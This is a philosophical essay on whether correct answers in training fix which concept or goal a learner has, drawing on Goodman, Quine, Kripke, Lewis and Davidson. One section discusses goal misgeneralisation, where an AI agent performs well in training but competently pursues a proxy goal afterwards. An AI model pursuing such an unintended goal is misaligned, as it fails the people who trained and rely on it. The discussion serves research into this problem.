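# Whether correct behaviour on training cases fixes which concept or goal a learned agent has

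## The question and the terms it needs

Animals, children and computer programs can all learn from examples to sort things into kinds. A trainer presents a finite number of items, rewards or corrects each response, and stops when the learner gets every one of them right. This perfect record does not settle how the learner will treat new items, because any finite set of correct answers fits many rules that would classify new items differently. Philosophers ask what, if anything, makes it true that a creature sorts by one concept and not by another. Researchers in artificial intelligence face the same problem as a practical worry about goals, since a system can do exactly what its makers want throughout training and later turn out to pursue something else.

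The *training cases* are the finite set of situations on which someone rewarded or corrected the learner, or fitted it to data. *Discrimination* means responding differently to things of different kinds, whether or not the responder classifies them. A pigeon that pecks at one shape and ignores another discriminates between shapes, and a vending machine that rejects foreign coins discriminates between coins.

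The *extension* of a concept is the set of all things it applies to, including things nobody has yet come across. This usage follows *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951), which defines the extension of a general term as the class of all entities of which the term is true. *Content* is what a mental or internal state is about, and it determines when the state is correct or mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains content through the idea of accord. If someone believes that the cat is on the mat, a cat on the mat accords with the belief and a cat on the roof does not. If someone intends to see a play on Wednesday, going to the theatre that day accords with the intention, while staying at home to mark exams does not. Accord therefore applies both to beliefs, which can be true or false, and to aims, which can succeed or fail.

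### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose every item a learner could meet is red or blue, round or square, and large or small, so there are eight possible items. A trainer labels five of them, and after training the learner gives the right answer on all five. The table shows the labels beside three rules the learner could have learned.

| Item | Training label | "Red" | "Red or round" | "At least two of: red, round, large" |
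|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red round | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Small red round | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Large red square | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Large blue square | no | no | no | no |
| Small blue square | no | no | no | no |
| Small red square | none | yes | yes | no |
| Large blue round | none | no | yes | yes |
| Small blue round | none | no | yes | no |

Every rule in the table classifies all the training items correctly, but any two of them disagree on at least one of the remaining items. Other rules also fit the training labels. Each of the three unlabelled items can fall inside or outside the extension, independently of the other two, so 2³ = 8 different extensions agree with every label. This is a case of *underdetermination*, which means that the evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses.

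A *separating case* is a situation in which two hypotheses predict different behaviour. The small red square separates "red" from "at least two of red, round and large". It does not separate "red" from "red or round", for which a tester needs something blue and round. In this example, testing any one of the unlabelled items cuts the eight candidate extensions to four, because four include the item and four exclude it.

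Vidal's university lecture slide *Unbiased Learner* gives the general form of the result. If a learner may consider every possible rule, the number of rules is two to the power of the number of items, and the rules that fit the training cases split evenly on every unseen item. The learner therefore cannot generalise and would have to see every item before it had the concept.

With more features, many more extensions can agree with the labels. Twenty yes/no features, enough to describe a four-by-five grid of black or white squares, give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible items. If the trainer labels 10,000 different items, slightly less than one per cent, 1,038,576 remain unlabelled. The number of extensions that agree with every label is 2 to the power of 1,038,576, which has more than 312,000 digits. Labelling another 10,000 items would reduce the exponent to 1,028,576.

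Learners do generalise, often well, so something besides the labels must favour some rules over others. This is usually called *inductive bias*, meaning whatever in a learner, apart from the training cases, makes it generalise one way and not another. According to *7.6 Limitations*, from an online artificial intelligence textbook at artint.info, the most common bias is a preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. In the table above, that preference would presumably favour "red". But simplicity depends on the vocabulary used to describe the items. The textbook shows this by taking items built from three yes/no variables and describing them again with new variables defined from the original ones.

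A bias helps with some concepts at the expense of others. Five items can be labelled in 2⁵ = 32 ways, so a learner that always draws the same conclusion from the same labels can reach at most 32 of the 2⁸ = 256 possible extensions after training on those five items. Dietterich (1989), in *Limitations on Inductive Learning*, used counting arguments to prove an upper limit on how many concepts a learner can reliably acquire, even approximately, from a given number of examples. He also tested three algorithms, including a decision-tree learner and a neural network, on concepts defined over three yes/no features, and all three performed very poorly. That result concerns the whole range of possible concepts, so it is not evidence that the algorithms fail on the concepts people care about, which their biases may well favour.

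### Three questions about one learner

When people ask what a learner has really learned, they often run together three questions that call for different kinds of evidence.

The most familiar question is whether an observer can know which concept the learner acquired. This is an ordinary empirical question, which the observer can investigate by running more tests chosen to separate the likely hypotheses, studying the learner's bias, or examining the mechanism inside it. The count shows that a record of correct answers is not enough by itself to identify the concept, but it doesn't rule out identifying it in these other ways.

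One can also ask whether anything makes it one concept and not another. Here the difficulty would remain even for an observer who knew everything there was to know about the learner. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, whose 1982 book on Wittgenstein features an imaginary sceptic. The sceptic asks what makes it true that a person meant addition by "plus", when some other function would have given the same result on every sum the person has ever done. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic's worry is metaphysical. He grants that the person remembers everything perfectly and makes no slips in arithmetic, and he asks whether there is any fact about what the person meant for that perfect memory to recall. (Not everyone reads him this way: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hannah Ginsborg as a dissenter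 on how far his argument differs from ordinary scepticism about knowledge.)

An answer to the sceptic has to meet what the same article calls the extensionality condition. Whatever fact gives the word "green" its meaning must determine which things "green" correctly applies to. For the learner in the table, a fact can fix the learner's concept only if it selects one of the eight extensions. The list of the learner's past answers fails this condition because it is compatible with all eight.

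The remaining question is whether the learner has a concept at all. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, reserves the word "concept" for cases where it makes sense to speak of a mistake from the creature's own point of view. Such a mistake is an *error by the agent's own lights*, meaning one measured against the agent's own classification or aim rather than an observer's. He does not count the ability to discriminate items with a certain property as having the concept of that property. If it were enough, he points out, earthworms would have the concepts of dry and moist, and sunflowers would have those of day and night. By that standard, an octopus trained to react differently to a "V" and a "W" has shown only that it can discriminate between them.

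This is partly a decision about how to use the word "concept", as Davidson acknowledges. A reader may prefer to say that octopuses have simple concepts, but the distinction he wants to draw would remain. It is between a disposition to respond differently to members of a class than to other things and a disposition to respond to them *as* members of that class.

A very simple program shows that the questions are separate. Suppose the program consists only of a stored list with "yes" or "no" against each of the eight items, and these answers match the column for "red". Anyone who reads the list knows every answer the program will give, including its answers on unseen items. We can still ask whether anything about the program makes those answers about redness, and whether a wrong entry could be a mistake by the program's own standard as well as by its user's.

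The answers also constrain one another. If nothing makes the learner's concept one concept rather than another, an observer has no particular concept to discover, however many tests he runs. Even if the learner has no concept at all, the observer can still find out which items it would respond to, which is enough for many practical purposes. The buyer of a sorting machine, for example, wants to know what it will do with the next item on the belt. People rely on more than the machine's ability to tell items apart when they explain or predict its behaviour by what it takes an item to be, or by what it is trying to achieve.

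### Concepts that apply to exactly the same things

The count above treats two rules as one whenever they pick out the same items, so it understates the number of concepts that fit the training. In what became a standard example, Quine wrote that the terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are "perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning". Suppose they are alike in extension, so that every creature with either organ also has the other. A learner trained to pick out creatures with hearts will then be right about exactly the same animals as one trained to pick out creatures with kidneys.

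"Red" and "red or round" differ in extension, so a tester can check which concept a learner has with a blue ball, which only "red or round" covers. "Animal with a heart" and "animal with a kidney" apply to exactly the same actual animals, so no test on actual animals can separate them, even one that covered every animal that will ever live.

Quine thought the two terms agree because of accidental facts. A creature with a heart and no kidney is easy to describe. If a surgeon produced one, it would be a separating case, but the two concepts would then no longer have the same extension. A tester can ask a person what he would say about such a creature, but the reply is useful only if he understands the description, so the method does not work for a pigeon. Some pairs of concepts agree in every possible case. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, so no triangle,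 real or imagined, could show which of the two concepts a learner uses.

If a learner who sorts animals by whether they have hearts differs from one who sorts them by whether they have kidneys, the difference must lie in something other than the sorting. It might lie in how each learner tells the animals apart (one might listen for a heartbeat, for example) or in what else each believes about the animals it picks out. It is disputed whether such facts can fix the content of a concept, but the list of right answers does not include them.

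### From concepts to goals

For an agent that acts, the question "which concept?" becomes "which goal?". An agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a trained network, that maps what it observes to what it does. In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, a *reward function* scores the agent's behaviour, and training adjusts the policy to raise the scores. The agent's *goal* is what it aims at, if it aims at anything, and determines which outcomes count as its success. This goal can differ from what the reward function scores highly.

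The learner in the table needs little change to become an agent. Suppose it is a robot that earns a reward for carrying red objects to a bin and loses points for carrying blue ones. In training it meets only the five labelled items, and it learns to carry the three red ones and leave the two blue ones alone. The *intended goal*, the one its trainers had in mind, is to collect red things. A *proxy goal* is an aim that differs from the intended one but leads to the same behaviour on almost all the training cases. One proxy goal here would be to collect whatever is red or round. A robot with either goal earns full reward until it comes across a blue ball. The reward function covers the blue ball too, but training gave the robot scores only for the five items it met.

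Researchers call the resulting failure *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent behaves correctly in training but, in new situations, competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that training a model on an objective does not guarantee that it will pursue that objective rather than a proxy for it. Its main example is a video-game agent that learned to reach a coin which, in training, was always at the end of the level. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) restates the definition with an intended goal G and a "behavioral objective" G′. A policy that scored well in training still acts capably in a new environment, but it scores badly there and appears to be optimising G′. The paper adds that this requires either a training environment that was not varied enough or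 a proxy that correlated with the intended goal in training but not later; in both cases, training included too few cases that separate the two goals.

The condition that the agent still acts capably excludes failures to generalise that suggest no alternative goal, such as a robot dropping the blue ball or driving into a wall. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) therefore counts goal misgeneralisation as a strict subset of generalisation failures. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from *goal misspecification*, in which the trainers state their goal badly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a learned goal can look right in training and prove wrong in use even when the trainers specified their own goal perfectly. The robot's trainers made no error in the reward, which they gave only for red objects.

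All three questions about concepts apply to goals. Observers may be unable to tell which goal a policy serves. There may be nothing that makes it one goal rather than another. And the agent may have no goal in the sense that a person has one. The definitions from AI research mostly leave this last possibility open. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a model that "behaves as though it is optimizing an unintended goal", and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the word "goal" for goal-directed behaviour. When the robot carries a blue ball to the bin, it fails by its trainers' standard. Calling the same act a success by the robot's own standard attributes an aim to the robot. Its behaviour with the five training items does not establish that it has one, because a stored list of instructions could produce the same behaviour.

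Two goals can also pick out the same things, as "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" do. If every round object in a warehouse happens to be red, a robot that collects red things will behave the same way there as one that collects things that are red or round. Even years of faultless work would be compatible with both goals.

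## Why a finite record of correct answers fits more than one rule

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that the common advice to carry on as before does not pick out one of the rival rules, because very different continuations count as carrying on as before under some description of the earlier cases. Goodman's problem starts from the cases observed so far, while Quine and Kripke later raised related problems that give the observer more evidence. Quine allowed every response a speaker would give to any stimulation, and Kripke's sceptic allows everything there is to know about the speaker, including her thoughts.

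### Goodman's "grue"

Goodman invented the word "grue". By the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, a thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before *t*. Let *t* be the end of 2030. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green. Every one of them is also grue, because it is green and someone examined it before *t*. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalisations disagree about an emerald that miners first dig up in 2031. According to the first it will be green, and according to the second it will be blue. (No emerald has to change colour for this. A grue emerald that is still underground at *t* has been blue all along.)

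Whether "green" or "grue" is simpler depends on the vocabulary used to define them. Goodman made this point in answer to the objection that "grue" is an artificial compound that mentions a time, whereas "green" is simple. He added a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue and observed before *t*, or green and not observed before *t*. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define a green thing as one that is grue and observed before *t*, or bleen and not observed before *t*. That definition of "green" mentions *t* just as our definition of "grue" does.

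Counting the rules that fit some training labels doesn't show whether a general principle, such as "expect the observed pattern to continue", could choose between them. Goodman's example shows that no principle based only on the form of the hypotheses can. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have the same form and the same record of success. If one is the better prediction, the reason must lie in the particular words or properties involved.

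### Quine's "gavagai"

An observer only has to wait until 2031 and examine new emeralds to find out what colour they are. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, described a case in which waiting would not help.

A linguist is trying to translate the language of a people whom no outsider has met, and he has no interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Rabbit". He tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in many situations and noting whether the speaker assents or dissents. (He first has to work out which native sounds mean yes and no. Quine suggests that he repeat the speaker's own remarks back to him and see which sound he gets in reply.)

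Quine called the complete result of such testing the sentence's "stimulus meaning". It consists of all the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to the sentence and all those that would prompt him to dissent, including ones that never occur. Quine argued that even if "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" had exactly the same stimulus meaning, the word "gavagai" might apply to something other than rabbits, such as brief stages in a rabbit's life or parts still attached to a rabbit. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are a rabbit stage and some attached rabbit parts, and the speaker would therefore assent in the same situations whichever of these the word applied to. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at one of its stages and some of its parts.

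The linguist could instead touch the rabbit's ear, then its foot, and ask in the native language whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the speaker says yes, the word seems to apply to whole animals, since an ear and a foot are different parts. But the linguist must already have translated the native words for "is the same as". If they mean "belongs to the same animal as", a speaker who uses "gavagai" for rabbit parts will say yes too. Quine held that a translator can keep any of these readings by adjusting the translation of other words. He concluded that linguists could write translation manuals that conflict with one another but are all compatible with "the totality of speech dispositions".

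Some translations are still wrong. George (2004), in *Linguistic Practice and Its Discontents*, points out that Quine's thesis is that many translations are correct, which implies that a correct translation has to fit certain facts. A manual that translated "Gavagai" as "It is raining" would not fit them.

Philosophers still dispute whether the compensating adjustments always work. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, explains that Quine's argument requires the reinterpretation to preserve the truth or falsity of almost all sentences, and he cites proposed counterexamples by Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor and attempts to fix the argument. Compound phrases could cause trouble. A brown rabbit with a white foot has an attached part that is white, but the speaker would presumably refuse to call anything there a "white gavagai". Someone who thinks "gavagai" applies to rabbit parts then has to say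 that the native word for "white" means "part of a white animal" in this phrase, and has to make similar repairs elsewhere. Even if he can make them all, his manual will be more complicated than one that simply talks about rabbits, though whether simplicity makes a translation true is a further question.

### Kripke's "quus"

Kripke's 1982 book presents its argument, in a phrase of his that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke". Its main example is a person who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. In the version that opens Verheggen's *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, a "bizarre" sceptic asks why the answer should not be 5. He suggests that in the past she used "+" to mean *quus*, a function that Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes out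 with the sign ⊕:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus agree on all 3,249 (57 × 57) pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56. Her past answers fit both rules, but the answer to the new question is 125 if she meant plus and 5 if she meant quus.

A person who adds may say that she was following a rule, not just collecting answers. Kripke's sceptic asks which rule it was, since she gave herself "only a finite number of examples" of it. She might explain that she learned to add by joining two heaps of things and counting the result. The sceptic then suggests that by "count" she meant *quount*. To quount a heap is to count it as usual, unless the heap was made by joining two others, one of which had 57 or more things in it, in which case the result is 5. Any rule she states will contain words, and he can ask the same question about those. She can't appeal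 to her thoughts instead, because the challenge also covers their contents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A mental picture or a feeling of confidence could accompany quus as easily as plus.

*Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* finds it strange that Kripke calls this a new form of scepticism while also drawing close analogies with Goodman, Quine and others. Quus is constructed in the same way as grue, but Goodman took the meaning of "green" for granted and asked which prediction about emeralds the evidence supports. Kripke's sceptic asks what made it true that anyone meant green by "green" and not grue. The sceptic also goes further than Quine, who accepted only publicly observable behaviour as evidence about meaning. Critics can object that Quine ignored the speaker's mental life, but Kripke's sceptic allows them to use any evidence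 they find there.

### What the speaker would have said

Nobody had ever asked the person for 68 + 57, but she would have said 125 if they had. According to the dispositional theory of meaning, she means addition by "+" if, for any two numbers, she is disposed to answer with their sum. Someone who meant quus would have been disposed to say 5, so the theory appears to answer the sceptic.

Kripke's first objection is that a speaker's dispositions are finite too. Reading out a trillion-digit number at one digit a second takes more than 31,000 years, so she has no disposition to give its sum with another number. Some function like quus will agree with addition on every sum she could finish in her lifetime and give 5 for all the others. A defender of the dispositional theory can appeal to what she would say if she had a far bigger brain and lived long enough. Kripke replied that nobody knows what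 such a creature would say. If we stipulate that it would answer according to what she meant by "+", we have assumed what we set out to explain.

The theory's defenders can answer the objection better by looking at how people add. Someone who adds in columns needs to learn only 200 elementary steps, one for each combination of two digits with a carried 0 or 1. For 68 + 57 she adds 8 and 7, writes down 5 and carries 1. Then she adds 6, 5 and 1 and writes down 12. She has practised all of these steps on small numbers, and the procedure is the same however long the numbers are. A few hundred ordinary dispositions therefore determine an answer even to sums that she could never finish, and a relay of people with the same training could finish some of them. This greatly weakens the objection. But the defender must treat her death halfway through a sum as an interruption and not as part of what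 she meant by "+", which leads to Kripke's other objection.

If a person means by "+" whatever function her answers follow, she can never be wrong about a sum, even though people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose she tends to forget to carry when she is tired, and would say 115 if you asked her for 68 + 57 late at night. The function she means would then have the value 115 for those two numbers, so her answer would be correct. The same reasoning applies to every other slip.

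Defenders usually respond that only some dispositions count, such as those she has when she is rested and checks her work, and that she will withdraw 115 if she checks it. The dissertation *An Essay on Saul Kripke's "Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language" (1990)* separates a "strict" version of the dispositional account from a "loose" one. Any looser version has to say which dispositions count without mentioning the right answer. This is difficult because a person may check her work twice and repeat the same slip, or let a confident teacher talk her out of a correct sum. To discount those cases and keep the others, the defender seems to need to know already that she meant addition. He could instead list the conditions in neutral terms, such as eight hours' sleep and three checks. That avoids the circularity, but some people will still make systematic errors under those conditions, and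 he will have to call their answers correct.

The objection about mistakes rests on a more general complaint. Kripke wrote, in a line that Davidson quotes in *Externalisms*, that the relation of meaning to future action is "normative, not descriptive". What a person ought to say, given what she meant, may differ from what she will say. Kripke suggested that what she ought to say depends on agreement with other speakers, but Davidson doubts that adding more creatures with the same dispositions can turn a disposition into a rule.

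### A network whose every output is settled

A trained neural network lets us consider the objection about mistakes without the one about finiteness. Once training ends and its numerical settings stop changing, the network computes a fixed function from inputs to outputs. (Language models usually choose words partly at random, but the network still fixes the probability of each choice.) The number of possible inputs is finite, because an image of a given size or a text of limited length is a finite string of digits. Unlike a person, the network therefore has a definite response to every input it can receive, so we don't have to speculate about what it would do with more capacity. The training cases do not determine which network training will produce, but once training has produced one, its responses to all further inputs are fixed.

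Suppose a network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 9,999, so there are a hundred million possible pairs. Its trainers fitted it to the 3,249 pairs in which both numbers are below 57. Given 68 and 57, it outputs 125, so it does not compute quus. Someone then runs it on all hundred million pairs. It outputs the correct sum for every pair except 8,417 and 2,956, for which it gives 11,363 instead of 11,373.

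Two people who have studied the complete list can still disagree about which rule the network follows. One says that it adds and has made a carrying mistake. The other says that it computes, without error, a slightly different function whose value for that pair is 11,363. They agree about every output the network has given or ever will give, but disagree about whether one of those outputs is wrong.

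Like the program that only stored a list of answers, the complete list does not mark any entry as a mistake. The network's user can call the odd entry a mistake because she wanted sums, but to call it a mistake by the network's own standard, she would have to appeal to something besides the list, such as how the network came about or how it works inside. The list also ends at 9,999, so it is as much a fragment of a function that gives 5 for all larger numbers as it is of addition.

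Networks that classify images also raise Quine's problem. The complete list for such a network pairs patterns of pixels with labels, not the things in front of the camera with labels. Quine stressed the same gap when he said that a stimulation, not a rabbit, prompts the speaker's assent, since a good counterfeit would produce the same stimulation. A real cow and a plastic one might produce identical images, both of which the network labels "cow". The network is wrong about the plastic one if the label stands for cows, but right both times if it stands for anything that looks like a cow. Davidson remarks that there is nothing wrong with a concept that includes the fakes.

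Quine eventually decided that translation should deal with the objects around a speaker rather than the stimulation of his nerves. George explains that nobody can observe another person's nerve firings in daily life, and that two speakers can understand each other perfectly even if their nerves are not alike. A tester can follow Quine and record which objects were in front of the camera. She can use this new list to learn which objects the network will call cows, but she still can't tell from it, as she couldn't from the old list, which answers are mistakes.

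The same is true of goals. If the makers of the robot that carries red objects to a bin worked out its whole policy, they might learn that it will also carry blue balls. They still would not know whether it is trying to collect things that are red or round, or trying to collect red things and mistaking blue balls for red ones.

### Lewis's natural properties

To say that the network adds but makes one mistake, we need a reason to prefer addition to the odd function that fits all the outputs. The philosopher David Lewis offered one. He thought that every class of things, however mixed, has a corresponding property, but that only a few properties are *natural*, meaning that the things that share them really resemble one another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish, being green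 is more natural than being grue, and being a sum is more natural than being a result of quus.

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, put natural properties to several uses, the clearest of which is in his account of laws of nature. He held that the laws are the regularities in whichever system of truths about the world best combines simplicity with informativeness. But if theorists may invent words, they can make any theory simple, however complicated it was. They can introduce a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true, then state the entire theory as "Everything is F". Lewis prevented this by requiring that the basic words of a theory refer only to perfectly natural properties. He argued that physics discovers which properties are natural, as when physicists found that neutrinos are not all alike, so the choice is not a matter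 of taste.

Lewis then applied the idea to thought and language. Several candidates may fit a person's use of a word equally well, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* explains that, for Lewis, some are "more objectively eligible" to be what she is referring to. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* describes this as a constraint in addition to fit, which favours interpretations that assign more natural referents to words. Plus and quus both fit the person's past sums, but on this view she meant plus because it is more natural, even if nothing in her mind singled it out.

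The proposal also allows for mistakes, because a more natural interpretation can be correct even when it fits the outputs slightly less well. The odd function fits all 100,000,000 of the network's outputs, and addition fits 99,999,999. If the naturalness of addition outweighs one misfit, the network adds and the remaining output is an error. The proposal does not imply that every calculator adds, however. A program whose code contains the definition of quus would give 5 for 99,996,751 of the same pairs. Interpreting the program as adding would make every one of those outputs an error, which is too many for any plausible weighting of naturalness to outweigh.

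### Whose standard of naturalness?

Earlier philosophers appealed to the fact that people find some things similar and others not. Davidson objects that "we move in a circle when we appeal to what is natural for us" to explain how anyone comes to have concepts. Lewis can answer this because his natural properties are meant to belong to the world, whatever anyone finds similar. On his view, an observer who had grown up with "grue" would be wrong to think it as natural as "green".

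That answer is most convincing for properties such as electric charge. "Red", "cow" and "rabbit" are not basic physical properties, so their naturalness has to depend on something like how directly one could define them in terms of the basic ones. This may not give the ranking people expect. A shape might be easier to define in physical terms than a species, with its ancestry and biology. If so, "cow-shaped" is more natural than "cow", and a child who calls a plastic cow a cow has made no mistake. Nobody has written out definitions of this kind, so an observer who declares "cow" the more natural concept is in practice letting his own sense of which concepts are normal shape the interpretation.

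It also matters how much loss of fit a gain in naturalness can outweigh. One wrong sum in a hundred million is an easy case. Suppose the robot is tested on all eight kinds of item in its world and carries the four red ones and both blue round ones. "Red or round" fits all eight choices, and "red" fits six. If naturalness can outweigh two misses, the robot is an unreliable collector of red things; otherwise it is a perfect collector of things that are red or round. Its makers will probably find the first description more natural, since they wanted red things. In other cases the proxy goal may be as natural as the intended one. "Reach the end of the level" is as ordinary a goal as "get the coin" for the game agent whose coin always lay at the end of the level.

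A further problem is why a learner's internal states should be about natural properties at all. One explanation is that the learner's inductive bias leads it to pick up on them. Experiments can measure that bias, but it would then account for most of why the states are about those properties, and naturalness would at most explain why a learner with such a bias does well. Lewis's defenders can reply, without inconsistency, that eligibility is part of what it is for a state to have content and needs no supporting mechanism in the learner. But this reply doesn't help anyone predict how the learner will treat the next item, because a learner with an unusual bias will follow that bias whatever concept we attribute to it.

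Philosophers also disagree about what Lewis's theory says. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues that "meaning = use plus naturalness" is at best a rule of thumb, and that his actual theory withstands Williams's 2007 objections. *No Work For a Theory of Universals (2015)* tries to replace the natural properties in Lewis's accounts of laws, reference and much else. If a replacement works for reference, Lewis's followers can no longer say that reference requires natural properties. The replacement will still have to rank green above grue, and we can still ask whose standard it expresses.

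Others reply to Kripke that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic kind of state, which does not consist of dispositions, mental images or anything else. Kripke discussed this view in his book and may have leaned towards it himself. It is hard to refute because its defenders reject the sceptic's demand for a more basic fact. Engineers can list every operation in a network, but if meaning addition is a further state, this view gives them no way to find out whether a particular network has it.

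Goodman's own solution relied openly on human practice. He proposed that people should prefer predicates that are better *entrenched*, meaning those they have used more often in past predictions. "Green" has a long history of such use and "grue" has almost none. He thought this history made "green" the right category, not that people had settled on "green" because it was already right. Critics soon challenged this proposal, and *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that it fails to solve his problem.

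Even if entrenchment is a good guide to which predictions to make, an observer cannot use it to determine what a learner's states are about. A newly trained network has no history of predictions apart from its training, so an observer who calls "red" better entrenched than "red or round" is describing his own community's habits. A history of the learner's own would not help much either. English speakers have used "green" in predictions for centuries, but all of those uses came before *t*, and every prediction that succeeded would also have succeeded if the word had meant "grue".

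## Davidson's argument that trained discrimination is not possession of a concept

Goodman, Quine and Kripke took their examples from scientists and speakers, who clearly have concepts, and asked which ones they have. The American philosopher Donald Davidson asked whether an animal needs any concepts at all to tell things apart. In the essay "What Thought Requires" (2001), he uses the fly to show how finely an organism can respond to its surroundings without thinking about them. A fly easily dodges a swatter, steering with the help of halteres, small organs behind its wings that act as gyroscopes.

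Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, notes that mice are very good at telling cats apart from trees, lions and snakes, but he denies that this gives a mouse the concept of a cat. To have that concept, he argues, a creature must be able to make sense of misapplying it, that is, of judging something to be a cat when it isn't one.

### The octopus and the two letters

Davidson's main example is an octopus trained to tell a "V" from a "W". His argument fills less than a page of "What Thought Requires", but it has six steps when written out in full.

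1. An octopus can learn to choose the "W" and leave the "V" alone.
2. Whatever it does next accords with some classification. If it now chooses a "V", its choice fits a classification that puts this "V" together with the earlier "W"s.
3. To call the choice an error, we therefore have to use our own classification of the letters.
4. A creature has a concept only if it can itself recognise that it has applied the concept wrongly.
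5. The octopus's record, including the choices that we call errors, gives no evidence that it can do this.
6. The record therefore does not show that the octopus has a concept.

Davidson credits Wittgenstein with the observation that any behaviour accords with some rule, which also makes quus possible. The octopus may get no food when it chooses wrongly, but the trainer decided which choice to reward. If the octopus's grouping looks unnatural to us, Davidson thinks that doesn't show it made a mistake either, because we are again applying our own standard.

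One might object that the octopus wanted the food, and so failed by its own standard when it missed. Davidson would probably reply that wanting something, in the sense that people want things, already involves thoughts that can be true or false. A creature without such thoughts only does better or worse. He says that an earthworm that eats poison has not mistaken one thing for another, because the poison was simply the stimulus that caused it to eat.

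The argument also explains the difference between responding to the members of a class and responding to them *as* members of it. An automatic door opens for people, but nobody thinks it takes them to be people. A porter lets in residents because he takes them to be residents. If he lets in a stranger by mistake, he has got something wrong by his own standard, and he can realise it when he sees the stranger's face in better light. If the door opens for a passing dog, it fails to meet its owner's standard, not one of its own.

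Davidson applies the same reasoning to aims. In "The Problem of Objectivity" (1995) he imagines someone designing a robot to survive in hostile country, with sensors, defensive strategies and an ability to learn. He says that the robot's mistakes would be mistakes only from the designer's point of view, because the purpose was the designer's. "Rational Animals" (1982) makes the same point about a heat-seeking missile. Someone who knows nothing about missiles may have no better way to explain its path than to suppose that it wants to destroy an aircraft. The supposition would be reasonable but false, because that desire belonged to the people who built the missile.

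### What the conclusion depends on

Any behaviour accords with some classification, and this holds for people too. Suppose a woman silently sorts cards marked "V" and "W" into two piles and puts one "V" among the "W"s. Her sorting fits an odd classification applied correctly just as well as the ordinary one applied carelessly. We would conclude that we can't tell from her sorting which concept she used, not that she has no concept of either letter.

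Underdetermination alone supports the same modest conclusion about the octopus, that we cannot tell from the record which concept it has. Davidson draws the stronger conclusion that the record gives us no reason to suppose it has any concept. For this he needs the premise that a creature with a concept can recognise its own errors. To show that the octopus has no concepts, he would also have to show that it *cannot* recognise a mistake, and a list of its choices between two letters does not show that.

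The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise about recognised error, which Davidson states in versions of different strength. The weakest requires only that it make sense to speak of a mistake from the creature's own point of view. In "What Thought Requires" he says that the creature must be able to recognise error, and two sentences later that it must be able to think that it may be wrong.

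A creature can meet a weaker version of these requirements without meeting a stronger one. If a man puts a letter in the wrong drawer by his own filing system and never finds out, he has made a mistake without recognising it, and his mistake meets the weakest version of the premise. A dog that starts down the wrong path, stops and turns back may have noticed that it went wrong, so it may meet the version that requires recognising error. Yet it may have no general idea that things can differ from how they seem. Only a creature that understands the difference between what it believes and what is so meets the strongest version.

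Davidson's case for the strongest version starts from the claim that applying a concept means making a judgement. To judge that a shape is a "V", one must know what would make the judgement true. He holds that anyone who knows this also knows that the judgement may be false. A critic can agree that every judgement may be false but deny that whoever makes one must also think that it may be false.

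### The learner who calls a bull a cow

Davidson uses the example of a person learning English to show the difference between misapplying a concept and applying a different one. The learner looks at a bull and says "That's a cow". She may have the concept of a cow and have misjudged the animal. Or she may be correctly applying a concept that covers both cows and bulls, in which case she has only failed to use the word "cow" as her teacher does.

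Davidson thinks that nothing in her use of this one sentence can settle the matter. Agreement with other speakers, Kripke's suggested standard, gives the same result in both cases, since her teacher would not have said "cow" of the bull. The teacher can also make mistakes. If he absent-mindedly points at a few bulls while teaching her the word, she cannot yet question him and will learn a different concept from the one he meant.

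Davidson's solution is to look at how her sentences bear on one another. Suppose she also learns to say "That's an udder", and usually says it when shown a cow but not when shown a bull. The observer can now ask whether she treats the lack of an udder as evidence that an animal is not a cow. If she agrees that the bull has no udder but still calls it a cow, her concept probably covers both sexes. If she takes the remark back, she probably has the ordinary concept and had misjudged the animal.

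The difference also shows up in how confident she is. Suppose a field holds ten cows, ten bulls and ten stallions, and someone picks one animal without telling her which. If "cow" covers only the females, she should put the chance that the animal is a cow at one in three, and at zero once she hears that it has no udder. If "cow" covers bulls as well, she should start at two in three and end at one in two, because ten bulls and ten stallions remain. Davidson thought an observer could use decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, to work out such degrees of confidence from a person's choices. Frank Ramsey had shown how to do this from choices between bets.

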